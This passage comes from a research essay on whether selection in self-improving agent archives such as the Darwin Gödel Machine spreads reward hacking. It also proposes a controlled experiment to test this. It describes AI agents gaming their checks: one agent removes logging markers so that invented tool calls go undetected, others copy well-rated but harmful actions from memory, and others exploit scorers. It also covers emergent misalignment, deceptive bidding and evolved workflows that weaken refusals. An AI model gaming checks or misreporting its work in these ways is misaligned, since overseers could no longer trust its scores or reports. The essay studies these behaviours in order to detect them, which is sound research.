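The output program is whatever the system produces for its task. In AlphaEvolve and similar searches, the archive stores these programs and new ones are made by modifying them, so children inherit an exploit directly. A scheduler that places three transactions out of 300 will keep doing so no matter which model wrote it. In the DGM, the output is a patch for someone else's software, and children don't inherit it. If an agent writes a patch that cheats, its children will cheat only if something in the scaffold or the model leads them to.

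A DGM agent passes its scaffold code on to its children. Node 114's scaffold lacked the markers, so any child would have started without them.

Agents that run on the same frozen model all have the same weights, so selection can't favour one set of weights over another. The invented test results came from the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any agent in the archive could have produced them, including the first.

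Some traits depend on two of these places. Claude tended to invent results when a conversation had become very long, so agents might do this less if their scaffold summarises old messages and more if it keeps everything. Selection could then change how often agents invent results without changing the model.

Inheriting the result of gaming also differs from inheriting a tendency to game. A child of node 114 would have had a log without markers, but it would have been no more likely to defeat the next check, because that depends on the models that write the edits. If the model is frozen, a parent can pass on a tendency to game only through the scaffold, perhaps as a note about which edits raised the score. This could happen in more ways in *Hyperagents*, where children also inherit the procedure for making edits.

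### Swapping the model

One way to locate a trait is to run the modified scaffold with a different model. If the trait persists, it is probably in the scaffold, and if it disappears, it needed the old model. Also running the original scaffold with both models shows whether the trait needs a particular combination of scaffold and model.

Zhang and colleagues did this with the DGM's coding ability. They took the original agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run, and tested both on 200 tasks with two models that the search had not used:

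| Model running the agent | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The evolved scaffold helped all three models, so much of the improvement is in the code. But the gain was four times as large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for o3-mini. In the original scaffold, the three models scored within four points of each other, and the newer Claude seemed no better than the older one. The evolved tools evidently exposed differences between the models that weren't visible in the original scaffold.

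For gaming, a swap has to measure more than the score. Suppose researchers ran node 114's scaffold with a model that never invents tool calls. On the check for invented calls, the expected results would be:

| Logging code | Model that invents tool calls | Model that never does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The check finds copied markers and gives no credit | Full credit, deserved |
| Node 114's | The check finds nothing and gives full credit | Full credit, deserved |

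Node 114 would get full credit whether or not its model invented calls, but the score would be false only if the model did. The false score requires both a model that invents calls and a scaffold that leaves nothing for the check to detect. Researchers would have to read the logs to tell the false score from the true one.

The DGM's published model swaps measured coding scores, not gaming. Ishibashi and colleagues' comparison of two models shows how often each starts gaming, but not whether an inherited trick keeps working under another model. A study of memory, described below, comes closer to testing this.

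### What the transfer tests rule out

Zhang and colleagues also moved their best agents between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 30.7%, so the SWE-bench agent made about nine tenths of the same gain.

The reverse transfer was much weaker. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. If the team used the same 200 tasks as before, the difference is nine tasks, which could easily be chance. Polyglot's exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so a search on them may do little to improve the tools an agent needs to navigate a large project.

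The team concludes that the improvements reflect general skill rather than "overfitting or exploitation of benchmark-specific artifacts". The transfer to Polyglot is good evidence against overfitting, at least for the SWE-bench agent. In another test, an agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

The evidence against exploitation is less direct. Changing the model leaves the scaffold and the scorer unchanged, so a trick in the scaffold would easily pass the test. The size of the gains is more informative, because an agent that avoided solving the tasks would probably score about the same with any model. The DGM's gain ranged from 10 to 40.5 points, which suggests that the models were still solving the tasks.

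Changing the benchmark would expose a trick that works only on SWE-bench. It would miss one that works on both benchmarks, which is possible because both grade an agent by running tests on its code. The transfers also measure the total gain, so an agent with real improvements and a small exploit could still do well. The claim is probably right for the main run, but the best evidence for it is still the ordinary engineering in the winning agent's six edits.

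### Memory and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into a model, a memory, tools and a workflow, and look for harmful changes in each. Memory, tools and workflow belong to the scaffold, so the experiments on them apply fairly directly to archives with frozen models.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing whether gaming persists when the model is swapped, the team wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. Each case contained a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one case, calm reassurance had received good feedback in the past, and the agent advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each chose, in more than 60% of cases, an action that had earned good ratings but harmed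 the user or the business. Without the record of past actions, none of the seven models did this in any case.

The behaviour therefore depended on the memory, although the model affected how often it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. The average rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4% when the models were told to treat the memories as references and make their own decisions.

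The team calls this deployment-time reward hacking. The term applies more loosely here than in node 114's case, because nobody was scoring the new request and the models were copying what had scored well before. The researchers also wrote the memories themselves, so the experiment shows how such a memory affects an agent, but not how often an agent would build one up.

A second version gives some evidence on that. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated requests and stored its own experiences. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. One lucky experience was enough to cause the change, without a population of agents or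 selection among them. In an archive that passes memories to children, every descendant of that agent would start with the same lesson.

Shao and colleagues also found harm unrelated to gaming. A coding agent summarised its experience of SWE-bench over three rounds and used the summaries as guidance. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison agent had no memory, so some of the change may come from having any coding advice in the prompt.

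Their workflow experiment is even closer to an agent archive. A system called AFlow searched for a better way to organise calls to a frozen model, guided by scores on short programming problems. After 20 iterations, the winning workflow generated three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the example the team examined, the combining step selected the most detailed answer, which was working malicious code, over one that only printed a message.

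This workflow scored well by solving the programming problems, not by gaming its scorer, and the loss of safety came with the feature that helped it solve them. This may be what biologists call hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because it is linked to one that selection favors. But the experiment had no neutral control, and a workflow designed without any search might have the same fault. The result still shows that an agent's safety can change while its underlying model stays frozen.

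### Two meanings of misaligned

Researchers can agree on all the facts about node 114 and disagree about whether to call it misaligned.

On one view, gaming is a fault in the specification. *AI Deception* (2025) describes reward hacking as what results when a powerful optimiser exploits a misspecified proxy reward. That description refers to a reward and an optimiser, and it doesn't require the agent to want anything. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it a mathematical form. If *r*\* is what the developers want and *r̃* is what they measure, the gap is:

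Δ = *r*\* − *r̃*

Gaming occurs when optimisation favours outputs that raise *r̃* while lowering *r*\*. The two differ because a scorer reduces many things people care about to one number, so it can give good and bad behaviour the same score.

Node 114 is a borderline case under the strict definition, because Zhang and colleagues report that it didn't solve the problem of invented tool calls but don't say that it made the problem worse.

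On the other view, breaking an explicit instruction to get a higher score is misaligned behaviour, whatever caused it, so removing the markers would count. People who hold this view can point out that instructions exist because scorers are imperfect, so an instruction gives no protection if a system follows it only when the score rewards doing so.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers some support for both views. It traces gaming to compressed scores, but it also argues that a model trained on shortcuts can learn to treat the scorer as separate from the task, and that this habit can grow into deception. It ranks gaming in four levels, from exploiting surface features such as length to altering the tests and logs people use to observe the system. Node 114 reached the top level in two edits, possibly by accident, so the level may depend more on what an agent can edit than on how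 advanced its gaming is.

The practical difference is in what each view predicts elsewhere:

| New situation | If gaming is only a fault in the scorer | If the system tends to put the score before instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers repair the flaw | Gaming stops | Other kinds of gaming replace it |
| Another task has a different flaw, and the instructions forbid using it | Gaming occurs only when an edit happens to hit the flaw | Gaming occurs more often than accidents would explain |
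| The task has no score | Nothing carries over | Nothing carries over, unless the tendency is part of a broader change in the model |

For frozen models, the evidence on repairs mostly favours the first view, because Thaman's stronger protections stopped most of the gaming. The second view fits better when training changes the model. Beigi and colleagues found that their model switched to exploiting the weaknesses they had left open.

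The prediction also depends on whether it is about the agent's code or the models that planned and wrote the edit. If someone moved node 114's code to a benchmark with no marker check, it would write its log in a slightly different format and do no harm. Nothing in the code would lead it to break another instruction. The models might break one, but the run didn't change them, so they would have had the same tendency before it started.

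Removing the markers can reasonably be called misaligned behaviour, because it defeated a clear instruction. But it would be misleading to call node 114 a misaligned agent that the archive had evolved, if that means an agent likely to misbehave in new situations because of what it inherited.

### When training rewards gaming

The concern about broader misalignment comes mainly from experiments that change a model's weights. The best known is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. It found that models which learned to game coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved on unrelated tests, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training rewards one narrow bad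 habit and a wider change appears.

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's study exactly because its training environments and model weights are private. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore built a similar experiment with four open models. They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes.

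When the prompt included the loopholes, all four models learned to use them under most settings, despite the request. This is the behaviour that matters under the second view of misalignment, and here the reward for it changed the models' weights.

The misalignment that followed was less consistent. The team combined several tests into an overall rate of misaligned answers. In the four prompted runs with the worst examples, the rate was 4.0% to 6.4%. Among the models that had learned the loopholes from documents and then used them, it was 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where one model misbehaved 65% of the time.

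Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed. One of these models drifted slightly towards misalignment too, so the team couldn't attribute all of the change in its gaming counterpart to gaming. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment rate before any reinforcement learning. When the team combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model became less misaligned than its comparison. Gaming can apparently spread into wider misbehaviour, but learning to game doesn't reliably cause it.

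Experiments that train models directly on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, have also had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small properties of the training data had large effects. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length.

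*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the model's internal representation before training. It found that training affected the answer less when the prompt was further away. If gaming generalizes the same way, a model rewarded in training for editing graders should be most likely to misbehave on similar coding tasks and less likely to in ordinary conversation.

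None of these experiments shows that a frozen-model archive produces broader misalignment. In all of them, the bad behaviour changed the model's weights, whereas a successful exploit in a frozen-model archive changes only the stored code. The experiments do suggest that a proposer whose earlier training rewarded gaming could bring broader misalignment into an archive from the first iteration, and that every agent would share it.

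### Searches that also train the model

Some newer systems remove that barrier. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines an AlphaEvolve-style search with reinforcement learning. At each step, the system draws 32 parent programs and has one model write 16 children for each, 512 in total. The scorer grades the children, and the scores determine which programs stay in the database, as usual. The scores also serve as rewards for updating the model before it writes the next batch.

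On circle packing, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a best score of 2.5225 with training, compared with 2.2491 without training after three times as many steps. The team then froze the trained model from step 150 and used it in new searches. It improved programs faster than the original model did, both on circle packing and on problems it had not trained on. Rewarding the model only for producing valid edits gave no such benefit, so the model trained on scores had learned more than the edit format.

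This tests whether a trait in the weights transfers. The trait was a useful skill, and the paper's experiments don't test whether gaming would transfer too. But the training step would reward an undetected exploit just as it would an honest improvement. It gives negative rewards to programs that fail the validity checks, so it would reinforce only exploits that the checks missed.

Exploits that have shaped the model's weights would also be harder to remove. The scorer for circle packing tolerated overlaps of up to one millionth. To meet a stricter rule, the team shrank the circles slightly, and the larger model's result was still better than AlphaEvolve's. That kind of correction works on a finished program, but deleting an exploit from the database would not undo its effect on the weights, and the model might write it again in the next batch.

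Training can also make a model more susceptible to a bad memory. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, studied systems in which a model sets itself problems, solves them and learns from the results. They used the memory test from *Your Agent May Misevolve* to measure how often each model resisted a misleading record of past success:

| Starting model | Before self-training | After self-training | Self-training with a supervisor |
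|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 73.2% |

Resistance fell in five of the six models. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 41, so the two smallest declines are two or three cases each, but the three largest are between eight and eleven. The self-training used coding and reasoning problems and didn't include these memories, so the models became more susceptible to this kind of gaming without having practised it.

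The supervisor, another language model that reviewed the training and added feedback to the prompts, seemed to reverse much of the damage. However, its written rules described reward hacking as overcompensating to satisfy past preferences, with "unnecessary freebies" as an example. That closely resembles the refund cases in the test, so the improvement may partly reflect coaching for the test.

The declines in *ANCHOR* came from new weights, so its lesson for a frozen-model archive is limited to the memories themselves. That limit may not last, because Zhang and colleagues envision later versions of the DGM whose agents rewrite their own training scripts and produce new models. A child could then inherit weights as well as code, and agents in the same archive could differ in their tendency to game. Selection could act on that tendency, which current archives keep fixed.

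## What these systems lack as experiments on misalignment

Researchers built agent archives to get better agents, and they skipped most of the steps needed to test whether selection produces misaligned ones. For such a test, they would choose a trait in advance and measure it in every agent. They would compare runs in which the score affects reproduction with neutral controls in which it doesn't, and repeat each kind of run several times. Each run would last long enough for the trait to spread, and they would then test the resulting agents in new situations. The missing steps limit what anyone can learn from the gaming found in these archives.

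### An experiment with simulated markets

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) took most of these steps in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds, with one arithmetic problem per round. All the agents ran on the same frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

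Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the neutral control, the program removed two random agents each round and copied from random parents.

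Nobody told the agents about the payments. The model that rewrote the prompts had only an instruction to vary them, so neither could scheme to make money. The averages over ten runs of each kind were:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
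| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Claude gets more sums right when it writes out its working, and the market favoured prompts that stopped it from doing so, including one with the line "Silence is mandatory".

Comparison with the control makes the accuracy market's effect look smaller and the token market's look larger. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the control. In the token market, it fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control. The control's rise wasn't statistically significant, though Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that the rewriting model tends to add detail. The control also replaced two agents per round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the accuracy market, so it probably overstates how far accuracy would have risen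 in that market without selection.

The experiment shows that selection can make a bad trait common as a by-product. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the agents in the token market broke no instruction and exploited no flaw they knew of. The team used only one model and one kind of task, and chose the task because the link between working and accuracy was already known. The runs also allowed few successive rewrites. The control replaced a tenth of its agents each round, so a typical final agent was only two or three rewrites removed from its founder.

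### How the archives compare

The table sets four sets of runs beside the simulated markets:

| Requirement | DGM, main runs | DGM, marker run | Vesper | Evo-Bench | Simulated markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait defined beforehand | Coding ability, not gaming | Invented tool calls, not gaming | Exploiting the scorer | Three forms of gaming | Accuracy and token use |
| Measure applied to every variant | Coding score only | Score for invented calls only | Yes with the filter on, no with it off | An AI system reviewed the logs of every run | Yes |
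| Neutral control | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Independent runs | One on SWE-bench, three on Polyglot | One described | Two per condition | One per model in the main comparison | Ten per condition |
| Length | 80 edits | 150 edits | About 90 to 740 programs | Up to 20 rounds | 25 rounds |
| Test in new situations | For coding, not gaming | None reported | None reported | For performance, not gaming | None reported |

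The DGM version without an archive ignores scores, but it has a single line of descent, so it isn't a suitable neutral control. *Hyperagents* has five runs per version and moves its evolved agents to a new job, but it tests only whether the improvements carry over, not whether gaming does. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu and colleagues gave every child a security score, which provides the required measure for insecure code. They also found hardcoded assumptions in the DGM's children, but they reported no count, so the measure is missing there.

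ADAS has a more basic problem. Its meta-agent can borrow from any earlier design, so researchers must decide which designs to treat as a new design's parents before they can count offspring.

### Agents that don't compete with one another

Selection in an archive also differs from selection in nature because it uses a score assigned from outside. A DGM agent's score depends on its own patches and a fixed set of tests, not on the other agents, which matter only when the outer program compares scores to choose a parent. One agent can't take another's computing time, sabotage its work or cooperate with it, so an archive can't show whether selection favours any of these behaviours.

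The scorer doesn't completely control reproduction in the DGM, because each agent writes its own children's code, and an agent that edits poorly produces fewer working children. But an agent's success still doesn't depend on how it treats other agents. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their markets, where agents don't trade or communicate.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents do act on each other. They bid for contracts, and a client chooses between them based on their claims, without seeing their real abilities. After a session, an agent reflects on it and rewrites its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive.

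Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Testing that would require a population in which honest and deceptive bidders compete over many generations, but the experiment had no population and rewrote each agent only once. The six models also lied in 84% to 94% of single bids before any rewriting, even when nobody had told them that deception was allowed, so the tendency was mostly there from the start. In the version called "neutral", the agent gets no guidance about honesty but still sees its results, so it isn't a neutral control.

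*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that training models to win customers, votes or attention on social media increased misalignment in 9 of 10 cases. This is also evidence about competition, but the paper trained or adjusted models instead of letting agents reproduce. Two other papers study selection in simpler systems. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) represents each model as a collection of beliefs, and a model's answers on alignment tests determine how much it contributes to the next generation. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests small neural networks and proposes an experiment on language models.

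Hintze (2026) removed the outside breeder in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. He points out that in systems like the DGM the language model is "the mutation operator, not the entity that reproduces". In his main experiments, a small model writes a text of about 1,800 characters. When run as a program, the text trains a new model to write the same text, and copying errors are the mutations. In one lineage, "ever" became "evs." in a comment that has no effect on the program. All 20 of the mutant's children inherited the error, and one of those children passed it to all 20 of its own.

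When Hintze applied selection to only part of the text, that part adapted and the rest drifted. He didn't test misalignment, but the result suggests a risk for archives. If the score doesn't depend on a safety feature in an agent's code, selection won't preserve that feature, and later edits may gradually break it even if no agent games the scorer.

### Cases that somebody noticed

The known cases of gaming are mostly conspicuous ones, because people tend to notice results that are too good or too strange. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a task that involved spreading work evenly among the specialised parts, or experts, of a large model. The winning trick was to give zero weight to 97% of the experts. Anyone who looked at that output would suspect something, but a program that cheated slightly on every tenth case might not raise suspicion.

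Some teams also use the score itself to identify gaming. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-scheduling task on which Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs that found the evaluation functions in the running software and used them to try several answers and keep the best. These programs typically scored above 0.015, while programs that didn't game the evaluation levelled off at about 0.01, so the team discarded everything above 0.015.

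Treating very high scores as gaming is a sensible way to clean up results but a poor way to measure gaming. It misses a gaming program that scores 0.012 and discards an honest breakthrough. It would also make a test of whether selection favors gaming circular, because if only high scorers count as gaming, gaming programs will have more offspring by definition.

Other cases of gaming disappear from the record before publication. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, calls gaming "a frequent failure pattern" but gives no rate in its account of the problem. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". An AI critic caught common exploits before the search began. When others appeared during a search, users often stopped it, changed the scorer and started again. A paper that describes only the final run would omit all of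 these exploits.

Collections of striking cases have the opposite bias. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes a first-hand account from a team that evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was, and the search found prompts that led this scorer to label safe answers as unsafe. The team fixed this by having a judge compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The account is good evidence that this can happen, but it omits how many prompts caused this error and how many a person checked.

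It would help a great deal to know how many variants were checked for gaming and found clean. Suppose a reviewer read the edits behind all 41 working children in the DGM's main SWE-bench run and found no gaming. If every edit had a 7% chance of gaming, a clean result would occur only about 5% of the time, so a rate much above 7% would be unlikely. If a report says only that the team "found no gaming", readers can't calculate such a limit without the number checked. Even with that number, the limit covers only gaming that the reviewer could recognise.

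Vesper comes closest to providing such counts, because its judge gave a verdict on every program when the filter was on. But Ishibashi and colleagues have no verdicts for the unfiltered runs, where exploits could spread. They could have had the judge record verdicts in those runs without removing any programs.

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, a defensible report of gaming should state the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole. The report should also state the unit of analysis, which is easy to get wrong in an archive.

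### Why the run counts, not the agent

One of Oved and colleagues' runs ended with 69 programs that all used the same exploit. If all 69 inherited it from one ancestor, the exploit arose only once, and treating the programs as 69 independent observations would make one chance event look like much stronger evidence than it is.

Agents in the same simulated market run can become closely related. In 8 of the 10 token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore averaged the agents in each run and compared ten runs with ten runs, rather than 200 agents with 200 agents.

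Small experiments can give weak evidence even when their results look perfect. Suppose researchers do four runs with selection and four without, and gaming takes over in all four runs with selection and in none of the others. If selection made no difference, any four of the eight runs would be equally likely to be the ones with gaming. There are 70 ways to pick four, and two of them split the groups perfectly, so the probability of a perfect split by chance is 2/70, or 0.029 (Fisher's exact test). That is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With three runs of each kind, there are only 20 ways to pick three, so the probability is 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the threshold.

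| Runs of each kind | Perfect split | One run goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

The last column shows the case where gaming fails to take over in one of the runs with selection. With only four runs per group, one such exception is enough to make the result non-significant. Recording the exact share of gaming agents in each run, rather than a yes or no, gives more information but doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value, which is still 0.029 when all four runs in one group rank above all four in the other. Making several comparisons requires a stricter threshold for each. Pilgrim and colleagues made 12 and adjusted their results for this.

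Zhang and colleagues showed with three runs on Polyglot that the DGM's coding gains recur. Testing whether selection affects gaming would take more than three runs with selection and three without, because a comparison that small could not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, whatever the outcome.

Observing rare exploits takes far more runs. The scheduling exploit came to dominate 3 of Oved and colleagues' 120 runs on that task. At that rate, a team would need about 91 runs for a 90% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

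### What the archives offer anyway

The archives contain flaws that their builders didn't know about, including the editable logging code in the marker run. These flaws show what sort of gaps occur when people are trying to build a good scorer, which a designed experiment can't show.

Stored ancestry also lets researchers analyze old runs in new ways. With the code changes from the marker run, an investigator could identify which of its 150 agents still write the markers and compare how many children agents with and without them had. The investigator could also count how many edits changed the logging code. This would cost little because it requires no new benchmark runs.

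The count would be incomplete because the DGM discards children that can't edit code. If gaming edits break agents more or less often than honest edits do, the rate measured among the survivors will be wrong. The count would also come from a single run, but researchers can get repeats by restarting from the same stored agent as many times as their budget allows.

### A design based on the marker run

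The marker run would make a good starting point because its flaw is known, the trick is simple and each agent attempts only three tasks. A feasible experiment would vary whether score affects the choice of parents and whether the gap in the scorer is closed. That gives four kinds of run, all with the same first agent, models and instructions, and with 150 edits each.

In the runs without selection, the program would drop the score term from the DGM's formula for choosing parents and keep the bonus for having few children, so that nothing else changes. All four kinds of run would have to drop the rule that stops perfect scorers from becoming parents. For perfect scorers, the diagnosing model would work from a task the agent passed instead of one it failed.

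When the gap is open, only the agent's own file writes the markers, as in the original run. When it is closed, the outer program also writes markers that the agent can't remove. The agent's file looks the same in both cases, as does the instruction to leave the markers alone. An agent can therefore delete its own markers in any run, but this can raise its score only when the gap is open.

The outer program would keep a separate record of every real tool call. A second scorer would compare this record with what the model claims to have run, for every child in every run, including those the DGM would discard. Neither the agents nor the models that write the edits would get any information about this scorer, and its results would not affect which agents reproduce. An agent would count as gaming a task if the ordinary scorer passed it and the second scorer found that it had claimed a tool call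 it never made. People who don't know which run a log came from would check a sample of the verdicts.

The team would also record whether each agent still writes the markers, because the deletion and the false score are different traits. The possible outcomes would have fairly clear meanings:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Gaming becomes common only with selection and an open gap | Selection spreads the trick because it pays |
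| Gaming is equally common with and without selection when the gap is open | The models produce it, and selection adds little |
| Agents delete the markers equally often in all four kinds of run | The deletion is probably tidying, as node 114's comment suggests |
| Without selection, agents delete the markers more often when the gap is open | The models respond to scores in the logs they read |
| With selection, deletion becomes common even when the gap is closed | The deletion hitchhikes on some other edit that raises the score |
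| Gaming is rare everywhere | The trick is too rare for runs of this length, or the models don't favour it |

The team would learn little about selection from the last result, so it should first ask the models for a few hundred edits of the original agent and count how many defeat the check. If the rate is around 2%, nearly every run will contain at least one gaming edit. If it is much lower, the team could start every run with one gaming agent among several honest ones. That would still test whether selection spreads the trick, but it would no longer show where the trick comes from.

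After the runs, the team would test agents from gaming and honest lineages on a task with a different flaw and forbidden shortcut. If the agents from gaming lineages cheat no more than the others, they inherited one trick rather than a tendency to cheat, which is the more likely result with a frozen model.

### What it would cost

Six runs of each kind, 24 in total, would allow for one exception. At the DGM's published prices, testing the agents would cost about $2,600 per run, or $63,000 for all 24.

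Writing the edits costs extra. The main SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, of which ordinary tests accounted for roughly $16,600. The remaining $5,400 paid for 80 edits and extra tests of the best agents, so an edit cost at most about $67. At that rate, 3,600 edits would cost up to $240,000, bringing the whole experiment to between $63,000 and about $300,000. The true figure could differ a good deal because prices have changed and some agents use more computation than others. The second scorer would add little to the cost because it uses logs that the runs already produce.

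Polyglot tasks cost far less, but the exercises may be too short to produce many invented tool calls.

A search over programs would be a cheaper way to start. One Vesper run with the stronger model cost $391, so 24 would cost about $9,400. The team could open or close a gap in the circle-packing scorer and have Vesper's judge record exploits without removing them. The stronger model already games this task often, so the first exploit should appear soon enough. But the experiment would show how selection acts on programs that cheat, and would be less informative about agents.

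### Whether a planted gap makes the result artificial

The experiment can't be used to estimate how often agents game their scorers in ordinary development, because the researchers chose to leave a hole in the scorer and could expect to find something that exploited it.

The objection that the gap is planted is weaker when the experiment is used to measure selection. The team would plant an opportunity for gaming, not the behaviour itself, and the opportunity would be the same whether or not scores affected reproduction. If gaming becomes common only when scores affect reproduction, the existence of the gap can't explain the difference. Biologists similarly add an antibiotic to a dish to learn how quickly resistance spreads, even though this can't show them how common antibiotics are in nature. There is also more reason to consider this gap realistic than most, because Zhang and colleagues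 created it by accident while trying to measure something else.

Reusing the setup has a more specific problem. The team's paper is public, so a newer model may have been trained on its description of node 114 and recognise the setup. It might then avoid the trick because the setup looks like a test, or use the trick because the paper shows that it works. The team could reduce this risk by changing the marker format and the cover story, and by replacing the single gap with several of varying difficulty. If selection multiplied gaming through both an easy gap and a gap that only one edit in a thousand finds, the result would be much harder to attribute to a convenient choice of flaw.
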